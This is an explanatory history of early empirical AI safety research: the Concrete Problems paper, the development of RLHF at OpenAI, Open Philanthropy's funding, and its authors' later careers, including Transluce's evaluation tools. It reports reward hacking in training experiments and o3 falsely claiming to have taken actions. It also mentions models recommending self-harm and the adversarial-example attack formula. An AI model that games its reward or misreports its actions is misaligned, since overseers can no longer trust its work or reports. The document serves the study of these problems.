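# Where the people behind the first empirical AI safety agendas went, and what they built

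## The bet on studying present-day systems, and three ways it could pay off

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm from future systems that outperform people. Before 2016, the few researchers who worked full time on those future systems mostly did philosophy and mathematics. Between 2016 and 2020, small teams at three laboratories instead ran experiments on the machine-learning systems of the day, which learn from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. The laboratories were Google Brain, which was Google's deep-learning research group; OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a non-profit; and DeepMind, a London company that Google owns. The teams bet that the lessons would carry over to far stronger systems.

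Members of those teams went on to found companies, lead safety groups and work in government institutes. The bet evidently had results, but it is less clear which mattered most. It may have been the methods, the people who learned to do the work, or the organisations they built.

### Theory first or experiments first

The older approach was centred at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) laid out MIRI's programme, which began from the worry that a system smarter than its designers may pass every test and then find a plan that no test covered. Soares and Fallenstein argued that designers therefore need a formal account of the problem the system is solving before they can trust a practical design. They compared this with chess. Claude Shannon's ideal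 chess player of 1950 searches the whole tree of possible moves, which no real computer can do, but without the idea of the tree nobody could explain why a given shortcut should work. MIRI wanted a similar formal account for general intelligence.

One of its open problems concerned Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction from the 1960s that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It assumes that the predictor observes the environment from outside. A real machine is part of the world it predicts, so Soares and Fallenstein asked what the ideal would look like for a predictor inside its environment. They also wanted theories of idealised decision-making, uncertainty about logical facts, and how to reason about agents more intelligent than oneself. A researcher could work on any of these problems without training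 a neural network.

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, argued for a different starting point, the possibility that developers reach human-level AI by pushing existing methods further, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and gave it a better than 10 per cent chance. Prosaic alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, on the assumption that advanced AI will come from methods like today's machine learning. If the assumption holds, researchers can already study roughly the right kind of system and gain little by waiting.

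Christiano did not think the problem was nearly solved, and he knew of no proposal that was ready to implement. Some at MIRI thought that nobody could align a system of this kind without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He replied that anyone claiming this was impossible would have to rule out every solution that might be found, and that no argument he had seen came close. If the sceptics were right, it was important to establish that early, because the world would then have to coordinate on holding the technology back.

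The two camps had some overlap. According to *New paper* (2016), MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time from July 2016 on a new agenda on advanced machine-learning systems.

### What "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed

Before Christiano named the approach, he and five others had drawn up a list of five problems to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine-learning system. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford; several of the six later led safety work at the largest AI companies. They explained the problems using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

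Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong goal. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way (negative side effects), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision (reward hacking). In other cases the designer could judge the result correctly, but it is impractical to do so often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the whole office about every object. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight. The learning process can also cause harm. The robot might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out mopping techniques (safe exploration), and habits it picked up in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

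For each problem, they considered possible solutions and how they could fail. For instance, one could discourage side effects by penalising the distance d(s, s₀) between the room's present state, s, and its starting state, s₀. But a robot under that penalty would also resist changes that people make. One could instead compare the present state with the one that would have followed had the robot stood still. The penalty would then exclude changes the robot didn't cause, but standing still is not always harmless, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy.

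The proposed experiments were small. One would test whether a program can learn a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, nearly as fast when it sees its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts. The next step would be Atari games, with the program requesting its score at a few well-chosen moments.

Both the modesty and the choice of audience were deliberate. In the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative and asked for practical work grounded in real machine learning. Amodei explained the reasoning in an August 2016 interview published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He wanted problems on which a researcher could form a guess, test it, find it half right and try again, though he did not dismiss the extreme scenarios.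 He was pleased with the reception and singled out Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of long-term AI risk, who had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought much of the earlier scepticism had come from vagueness, because researchers could not see how to work on the subject.

### Three lines of technical work

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. This works well when someone can write the reward as a formula, but nobody can do that for most things people want from a machine. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead gets the reward from people's judgments, in four steps.

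1. A model produces two or more outputs for the same task, such as two answers to one question.
2. People compare the outputs and say which they prefer.
3. Engineers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each output x a score r(x). In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent.
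4. The original model trains against the reward model. It produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Holden Karnofsky, the head of the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a lay example at a June 2017 event that GiveWell (2017) transcribed. There was no ready formula for a backflip, so people watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A reward model trained on such choices only approximates what people want. In another case of reward hacking, a model that trains against it for long enough can find outputs that score well but that people would dislike.

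Scalable oversight now means methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, such as having models critique or debate each other. In 2016 the emphasis was on the time that grading takes. A person who studied the clean office for hours could grade it properly, but training needs a signal that takes less time to produce. With stronger models, the harder case is work that a person could not grade even with hours to spare.

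Interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Training sets a network's millions or billions of numbers automatically, so researchers have to find out which parts respond to what and how they combine. Interpretability was not among the five problems, and Amodei and colleagues listed transparency only as a related topic, alongside privacy and fairness.

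### Results, people and institutions

A technical result is a method or finding that others can use once someone has written it down. For example, a company that never employed any of RLHF's inventors can read the published work and use the method to train a model.

Human capital is the skill, judgment and working relationships that people carry with them when they change jobs. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with others and which is hard to pass on in a paper. Someone who has spent a year collecting human comparisons knows which instructions confuse the raters and what the early signs of a failing reward model look like, and can use that knowledge at another laboratory.

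An institution is a team, company or public body that keeps doing the work after particular people leave. One example is Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. A smaller one is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which can take on new students as others graduate. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) lists the center's grant among Open Philanthropy's biggest academic grants.

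A single project can yield all of these, which makes credit hard to divide. The counterfactual effect of a person, team or result is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For RLHF, this effect may be smaller than the method's fame suggests. Amodei and colleagues had already described training a model to predict reward and using it where the true reward was missing, and they cited earlier work that had done a version of this with direct human feedback. Someone else might have brought the method to large models a year or two later, but there is no way to check.

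A team may draw people who would have succeeded in the field anyway, which is called a selection effect. A laboratory that hires the strongest graduates will have distinguished alumni even if it teaches them nothing, so impressive later careers are weak evidence of good training.

The bet could also do harm, because safety work can speed up progress in AI's general power as a by-product. The two schools differed on this effect, called a capability externality, from the start. Soares and Fallenstein restricted their agenda to tools specifically for building aligned systems, because they feared that powerful AI would arrive before anyone knew how to use it safely. Amodei and colleagues counted it as an advantage that progress on learning from sparse rewards would probably help reinforcement learning in general. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, doubted that safety and capability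 were separate technologies in a race, since much safety research needs a fairly capable system to study. That is a fair defence of experiments on present-day systems, but it also means that the research depends on the progress that worries the people doing it.

### What the backers said they wanted

The main funder had made growing the field a goal weeks before "Concrete Problems" appeared, so in its case "we trained the people" is not an excuse made up after the results disappointed. That funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mostly gave away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a main goal was to have more people, especially people with strong technical backgrounds, thinking about how to reduce the risks. He thought a growing field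 could be useful even if the work Open Philanthropy paid for was not, though the goal would go best if those people were doing good and plausibly useful work. In June, Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described the new paper as an example of the research he would be most excited to fund, and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of his organisation.

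Open Philanthropy said it recommended the largest early grant in order to gain influence. In March 2017 it explained why it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from the partnership "rather than simply from contributing funding toward OpenAI's work".

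Open Philanthropy's argument was roughly that if transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years, the leading laboratories would matter far more than organisations that worked only on risk. OpenAI and DeepMind looked like those laboratories. Open Philanthropy expected a close relationship with one of them to help it react to events it could not predict, make safety work more respectable, and give researchers who cared about safety better careers. It added that much of its other AI funding put building "a general field and culture" above any particular line of research. Its questions for reviewing the grant were whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether OpenAI's leaders still shared its views. They did not cover the number or quality of safety papers. In its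 published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not anticipate that OpenAI's safety researchers might leave and start a competitor.

Critics understood the grant in the same way. Hoffman (2017) titled a post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. A comment beneath it argued that if the money had really gone to a good safety programme that was hard to fund otherwise, that would be welcome news, but the published reasons for the grant would then be a gross misrepresentation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, an eighth as much as OpenAI received.

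These statements are good evidence of intentions, but they do little to establish merit. Amodei and Christiano, both at OpenAI by then, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the explanation before Open Philanthropy published it. The funder disclosed all of this itself.

Open Philanthropy also funded people directly, through fellowships for doctoral students. Its *AI Fellowship* offered a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees each year until the end of the fifth year of the doctorate. Fellows had broad freedom to decide which research was most valuable, and Open Philanthropy planned one or two gatherings a year to help them get to know one another. The programme had grown to eleven new students by 2022, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* in the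 grants list of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It was later paused.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate funding | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1.2 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2.3 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2.3 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1.0 million | Open Philanthropy |
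| 2022 | 11 | – | $1.8 million | Good Ventures |

That comes to 40 students for about $8.7 million, less than a third of the OpenAI grant. The fellows' careers also reflect a selection effect, since some of them would have succeeded without the fellowship. The 2018 class included Chris Maddison, a founding member of the project behind DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Noam Brown, whose poker program Libratus had already beaten top professionals.

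Karnofsky anticipated this difficulty. At the June 2017 event that GiveWell transcribed, he described a chicken-and-egg problem in which junior researchers avoid topics that no senior people work on, and senior people rarely switch topics. His organisation would therefore fund both groups and let each draw in the other, so nobody could later credit success to a single grant. Likewise, in histories of other fields that philanthropists had tried to build, the funder paid for everything that seemed promising, the field grew, and no one could say why. He could still count the good people working on the problem, ask trusted advisors how good they and their research were, and try to increase both the number and the quality.

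The researchers emphasized the technical work itself, at least in public. When Conn asked in an interview whether more people should be working on safety, Amodei said that "my main goal is just to get some good technical research done". He thought they could find out afterwards whether the field needed more people. He expected interesting results to appear first and researchers to follow them, as in any other part of science.

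## The six authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came mainly from Google Brain. Amodei and Olah shared the lead, and OpenAI described the paper as "led by Google Brain researchers" in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). Its three Google Brain authors, Amodei, Olah and Mané, all later left. Amodei was already at OpenAI when the Future of Life Institute published its interview with him that August, ten weeks after the paper came out. Olah also went to OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, according to his profile on the social-media app Flashes. Mané moved to open-source software.

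Christiano went from Berkeley to OpenAI and later to a government institute. His profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists his positions up to mid-2026.

| Author | Employer in June 2016 | Main posts since | Post in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI; the online journal *Distill* | Interpretability researcher at Anthropic |
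| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | OpenAI; Berkeley | Chief executive of Transluce; associate professor at Berkeley |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | OpenAI; Alignment Research Center | Technical adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (as of June) |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic, August 2024 to February 2025 | Chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab |
| Dan (now Dandelion) Mané | Google Brain | Protocol Labs | Not publicly known |

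### Six careers and no comparison group

All but Mané worked at OpenAI at some point. That alone makes it hard to credit the paper for the six's careers, because those five may have learned as much at OpenAI as from drawing up a list of problems together, and nobody can separate the two influences.

Some of the six were also exceptional before 2016, so their later posts partly reflect a selection effect. According to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei had helped lead Deep Speech 2, a project at the Chinese company Baidu that *MIT Technology Review* counted among its ten breakthrough technologies of 2016, and his Princeton doctoral thesis in physics had won a prize. Schulman had already co-founded OpenAI.

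A fair test would compare the six with equally promising researchers who considered safety work at the time and chose something else. The closest available comparison is a 2016 paper on TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, for which the bibliography dblp lists 40 authors, including Olah and Mané. The paper was not about safety, but its authors also included Ilya Sutskever, who later co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people, and Geoffrey Irving, who went on to safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind. The share who turned to safety is far higher among the six, but people who volunteer for a paper on safety are already interested in it. Google Brain seems simply to have had many people who would go on to successful careers.

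Six cases are enough to show that not all the early safety researchers stayed in safety, and Schulman's career suggests that it isn't always possible to tell who did.

### Jacob Steinhardt and Transluce

Steinhardt is the only author who built a university group. He finished his doctorate at Stanford and went to OpenAI as a postdoctoral researcher, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from the AI safety non-profit LawZero. Before joining the Berkeley faculty, he also worked for Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*.

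Five years after the first list of problems, Steinhardt and Schulman helped write a second, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), with Hendrycks and Carlini. It responded to the arrival of much larger models with four research areas: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering what systems do, and reducing hazards in deployment. Unlike the 2016 list, which sorted accidents by where the design or training had gone wrong, the new one gave monitoring its own heading, which makes sense once models are so large that their developers do not know everything they can do.

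The first author, Dan Hendrycks, was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, where Steinhardt was one of his two supervisors. He later founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. He is the clearest example of a Steinhardt student who went on to build an institution, though a student that productive might have done so under another supervisor.

Hendrycks and Steinhardt also worked together on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models in 57 subjects. Steinhardt's biographies credit him with designing it, but Hendrycks was the first author. For years MMLU was the most common measure of a model's general knowledge, and companies competed on it. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it advertised that its largest model was the first to beat human experts on the exam. A safety group had given the industry a target for general ability. It is hard to judge how much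 this sped up AI development, since companies had other benchmarks and would have found another exam.

In October 2024, Steinhardt announced Transluce, a non-profit laboratory he founded with Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its approach is a version of scalable oversight. AI systems produce far more records of their behaviour than people can read, so Transluce trains other AI systems to search the records and explain what they find. It makes many of its tools public because it thinks society cannot rely on developers "to grade their own homework".

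Its most widely used tool is Docent, which searches the step-by-step logs of AI agents. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, which tests complex command-line tasks. The Docent team reran the test, got a gap of 11.4 points, and compared one model's failures with the other's successes on the same tasks. They found a likely cause in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time on 49 per cent of its attempts, compared with 29 per cent for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one led by 7 points.

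That last comparison leaves out the tasks on which the newer model was slow, so it does not show that the newer model is better. But anyone who read only the leaderboard would have misunderstood why it scored lower. By Transluce's count, more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Schulman's current company. Anthropic used it in the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release.

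Transluce also looks for rare bad behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to train one model to find realistic prompts that draw an unexpected response from another. Using this method, it found that some open-weight models tended to recommend self-harm to users. When Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release, the model persistently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken.

Transluce released its largest evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental-health crisis and 77 variants of models that companies had released since May 2024. The newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis, but they sometimes still did badly when the signs were less clear, for instance when a user asked for fiction or role-play about suicide. The simulation was more realistic because OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about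 how real users talk to their chatbots, which an outsider could not have got without their cooperation.

Transluce has since announced a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, November 2026).

Transluce's independence therefore matters. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce disclosed that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unconditional donations. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. But an evaluator that gets more than a third of its income from people at two companies it evaluates could lose funding by offending them. The disclosure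 lets readers take this problem into account but does not remove it.

It is harder to say whom Transluce has trained. Steinhardt and Schwettmann supervise researchers through MATS, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*. But much of the staff arrived with experience. Neil Chowdhury, a founding team member, had worked on safety at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Neil Chowdhury*, and others came from DeepMind. So far Transluce seems to have recruited skilled people more than it has trained them. Transluce gives a modest and quite plausible account of how it might fail, which is that it could build good, widely used tools and still not keep up with AI development.

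### John Schulman

Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, which he had studied at Berkeley along with robotics. At OpenAI he was the main author of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 training algorithm. When a program learns by trial and error, a lucky result can lead to an update so large that it ruins the program. To limit this risk, PPO divides the probability of each action under the new version of the program by its probability under the old version. Once that ratio has moved about 20 per cent in the favoured direction, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it. OpenAI used PPO for the last step of RLHF.

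According to his biography at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he then led the creation of ChatGPT and co-led post-training from 2022 to 2024. Post-training turns a model trained to predict text into a usable product. Calling it either safety work or capability work would be artificial, because the same training made the model more likely to follow instructions, less likely to produce abuse, and far more popular.

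Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. By then he led alignment at OpenAI and sat on its Safety and Security Committee. The newsletter Obsolete described his departure as one of a series. OpenAI had disbanded its team for controlling smarter-than-human AI in May, and both of the team's leaders had left that month. At Anthropic, Schulman worked on aligning language models, with an interest in scalable oversight and in better written specifications of how a model should behave.

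Few people knew as much as Schulman about turning a language model into a product. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months, then in February 2025 joined another OpenAI competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had just started. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former safety lead, joined as well.

Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in January, in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, that several key employees had left Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI within a week. Schulman stayed, and in July the company released its first model trained from scratch. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at once. Anyone can download the weights and adapt them. The company wants to build "AI that extends human will and judgment",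 which is close to what alignment researchers want, but Inkling also adds another large model to a competitive market.

In September 2026, Patel asked Schulman what technical obstacle might keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Schulman pointed to weak judgment and to models that cannot check their own work well enough. He said a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times as productive. Checking the work is also the hard part of scalable oversight, so if he is right, progress on oversight would also improve capability.

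### Dan Mané

Mané, who now uses the name Dandelion and the pronoun they, studied philosophy at the University of Chicago and joined Google Brain as a software engineer. Protocol Labs' page *Dandelion Mane* describes their work at Google Brain as a mix of data visualisation and machine learning. On CypherHunter, a directory of people in cryptocurrency, they say they led the development of TensorBoard, a program that charts a neural network's training progress.

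The last paper dblp lists for Mané is "Adversarial Patch", from December 2017. Mané and four colleagues designed a sticker that anyone could print. When they put it on a table next to a banana, an image-recognition network classified the image as a toaster. Tom Brown, one of the four, later co-founded Anthropic.

Mané instead went to Protocol Labs, a company that develops open-source internet software, and built SourceCred, a system that scores people's contributions to open-source projects so that the projects can reward them. Mané's most recent public programming notebook dates from April 2021.

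### Safety research at Google Brain after 2016

Google Brain went on doing research that belonged to safety in the broad sense of 2016, especially on adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google had published a simple recipe in 2014. One works out, for every pixel x of an image, whether making it brighter would increase the network's error L, and then shifts each pixel by a tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

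x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

A person sees no change in the picture, but the network may confidently classify it as a different object. This weakness also matters for RLHF, because a reward model is a network that the right input can fool.

Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known researchers on such attacks, worked at Google when he helped write the 2021 list of problems. Catherine Olsson, who had also worked at OpenAI, was a research engineer at Google Brain when 80,000 Hours interviewed her about careers in safety. So people joined Google as well as leaving it, but they were individuals with related interests and did not form a lasting group with its own safety agenda. Goodfellow left for Apple in 2019, and Olsson later went to Anthropic.

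In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, which kept the safety team DeepMind had run for years. Rohin Shah, who came from the DeepMind side, headed its work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. Carlini stayed through the merger and moved to Anthropic in 2025.

Google Brain probably never built such a team because the people who would have led it left, though this is an inference. Amodei left within ten weeks, and OpenAI had more to offer someone with his interests. It had made safe AI part of its founding purpose, and on the day the paper appeared it said that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its toolkit for testing reinforcement learning. Within a year it also had its partnership with Open Philanthropy. Google already owned one laboratory with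 a safety team and had little reason to pay for a second team.

Google Brain's researchers had considerable freedom to choose their own topics, and their work on adversarial examples flourished without a dedicated team. Goodfellow's recipe still works and takes only a few lines of code. But when Olah left as well, Google Brain had lost both researchers who had led its best-known safety paper, and it had no group responsible for continuing work on the rest of the paper's list of problems.

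## OpenAI's human feedback team, 2017 to early 2021

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, with Dario Amodei as his manager. He had been writing since 2015 about training AI systems on people's evaluations of what they do, and the team grew out of this idea. He recounted its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which he wrote two years after leaving OpenAI, partly to answer critics who thought the work had done more harm than good. Its names and dates are therefore probably more reliable than its judgments about the work.

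Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align a powerful system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people cannot always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. He was more interested in possible fixes, such as iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants and a new assistant learns from the combined answers. These fixes also relied on learning from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong afterwards.

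He considered starting with a cheaper experiment in which a program would stand in for the human judge, but Amodei convinced him that using real people from the start would be more compelling.

### Robots and Atari games, 2017

The first project was a collaboration with DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the true score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each lasting a second or two. They took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. A reward model learned from their choices while the program trained against it.

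On eight robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. At the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The backflip that Karnofsky described took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, although the researchers made those comparisons themselves. Each result with human raters came from a single training run, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

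The more important finding was that the cost of human judgment was no longer the obvious bottleneck. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25, and that five hours of rating would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reported an early case of reward hacking against a learned reward. When the team collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. To prevent this, raters had to keep judging new behaviour as the program changed.

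### From Atari to text, 2017 to 2019

Christiano wanted a version with language models by the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later estimated both dates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who went on to create OpenAI's first GPT models, helped him build a prototype on an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

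Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, in which two models argue and a person picks the winner. He was more convinced than Christiano that both should be studied using language. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own software for handling large language models because other OpenAI staff were still developing GPT-2.

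The team's first results were mixed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Raters hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs at a time. One task was to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After the model was trained on 5,000 choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time.

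A model that trains only to please a reward model can drift into nonsense, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y to prompt x. The model in training gives that output a probability of π(y|x), and the original model gives it ρ(y|x). If training has made an output much more likely, the logarithm is large and the reward falls. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerful writing produced strings of words like "instantly easily easily easily". Later RLHF projects kept the penalty.

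Summaries were harder. The team collected 60,000 choices from raters, who preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, though, and raters liked the first three sentences of the text even better as a summary. Nobody had told them to penalise copying, and copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The model had done well by the raters' standards, which differed from the researchers' own. Two of the researchers agreed on the best of four outputs about 60 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

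During one training run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while being trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

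### Better data, 2020

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team, which OpenAI called Reflection. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), was largely an attempt to fix the raters' side of the process. The team collected judgments in large batches rather than continuously during training, which made quality easier to check. They also trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters now agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73 per cent. The gap between raters and researchers had gone, although the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019 because these comparisons had only two options.

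The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained versions of GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters over Reddit users' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43 per cent of the time. Part of the gain came from the models learning to write longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, people still preferred the largest RLHF model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

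They also measured how far one can trust a reward model. They trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, optimizing each one more strongly than the last. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually people gave lower ratings to the summaries that the reward model scored higher. Christiano had expected this problem, and here it appeared in a setting where it was harmless and easy to see.

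The final 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days to train, and raters spent thousands of hours producing the data. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human-written summaries as well. Their experiment therefore does not establish how well a model trained only to imitate such summaries would have done for the same money, which became one of the main points in the later argument over harm.

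### InstructGPT and the handover

The method now looked ready for products, and some of the team began applying it to the models OpenAI sold. Ryan Lowe ended up leading that effort, which became a separate team. Others worked on scalable oversight. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised the summaries, so that a rater could judge each step without reading the book. About 5 per cent of the model's whole-book summaries matched human-written ones in quality. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, his co-author from DeepMind, took over. Human feedback stayed central to the team's programme, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

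The production work led to InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. It started from GPT-3, which predicts the next word of a text and often ignores what a user asks for. About 40 contractors provided the human data. GPT-3 first learned to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, PPO, Schulman's algorithm, trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

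Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs in 85 per cent of comparisons, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 was first given a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

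Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 GPT-3 needed. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones. This was good news for anyone who feared that companies would skip alignment because of its cost. It also meant alignment research could make a product much more attractive for very little money, which is a capability externality by almost any definition.

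| Year | Paper | What people judged | Human data | Authors who later led safety work outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Clips of robots and Atari games | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | Christiano, Amodei, Leike |
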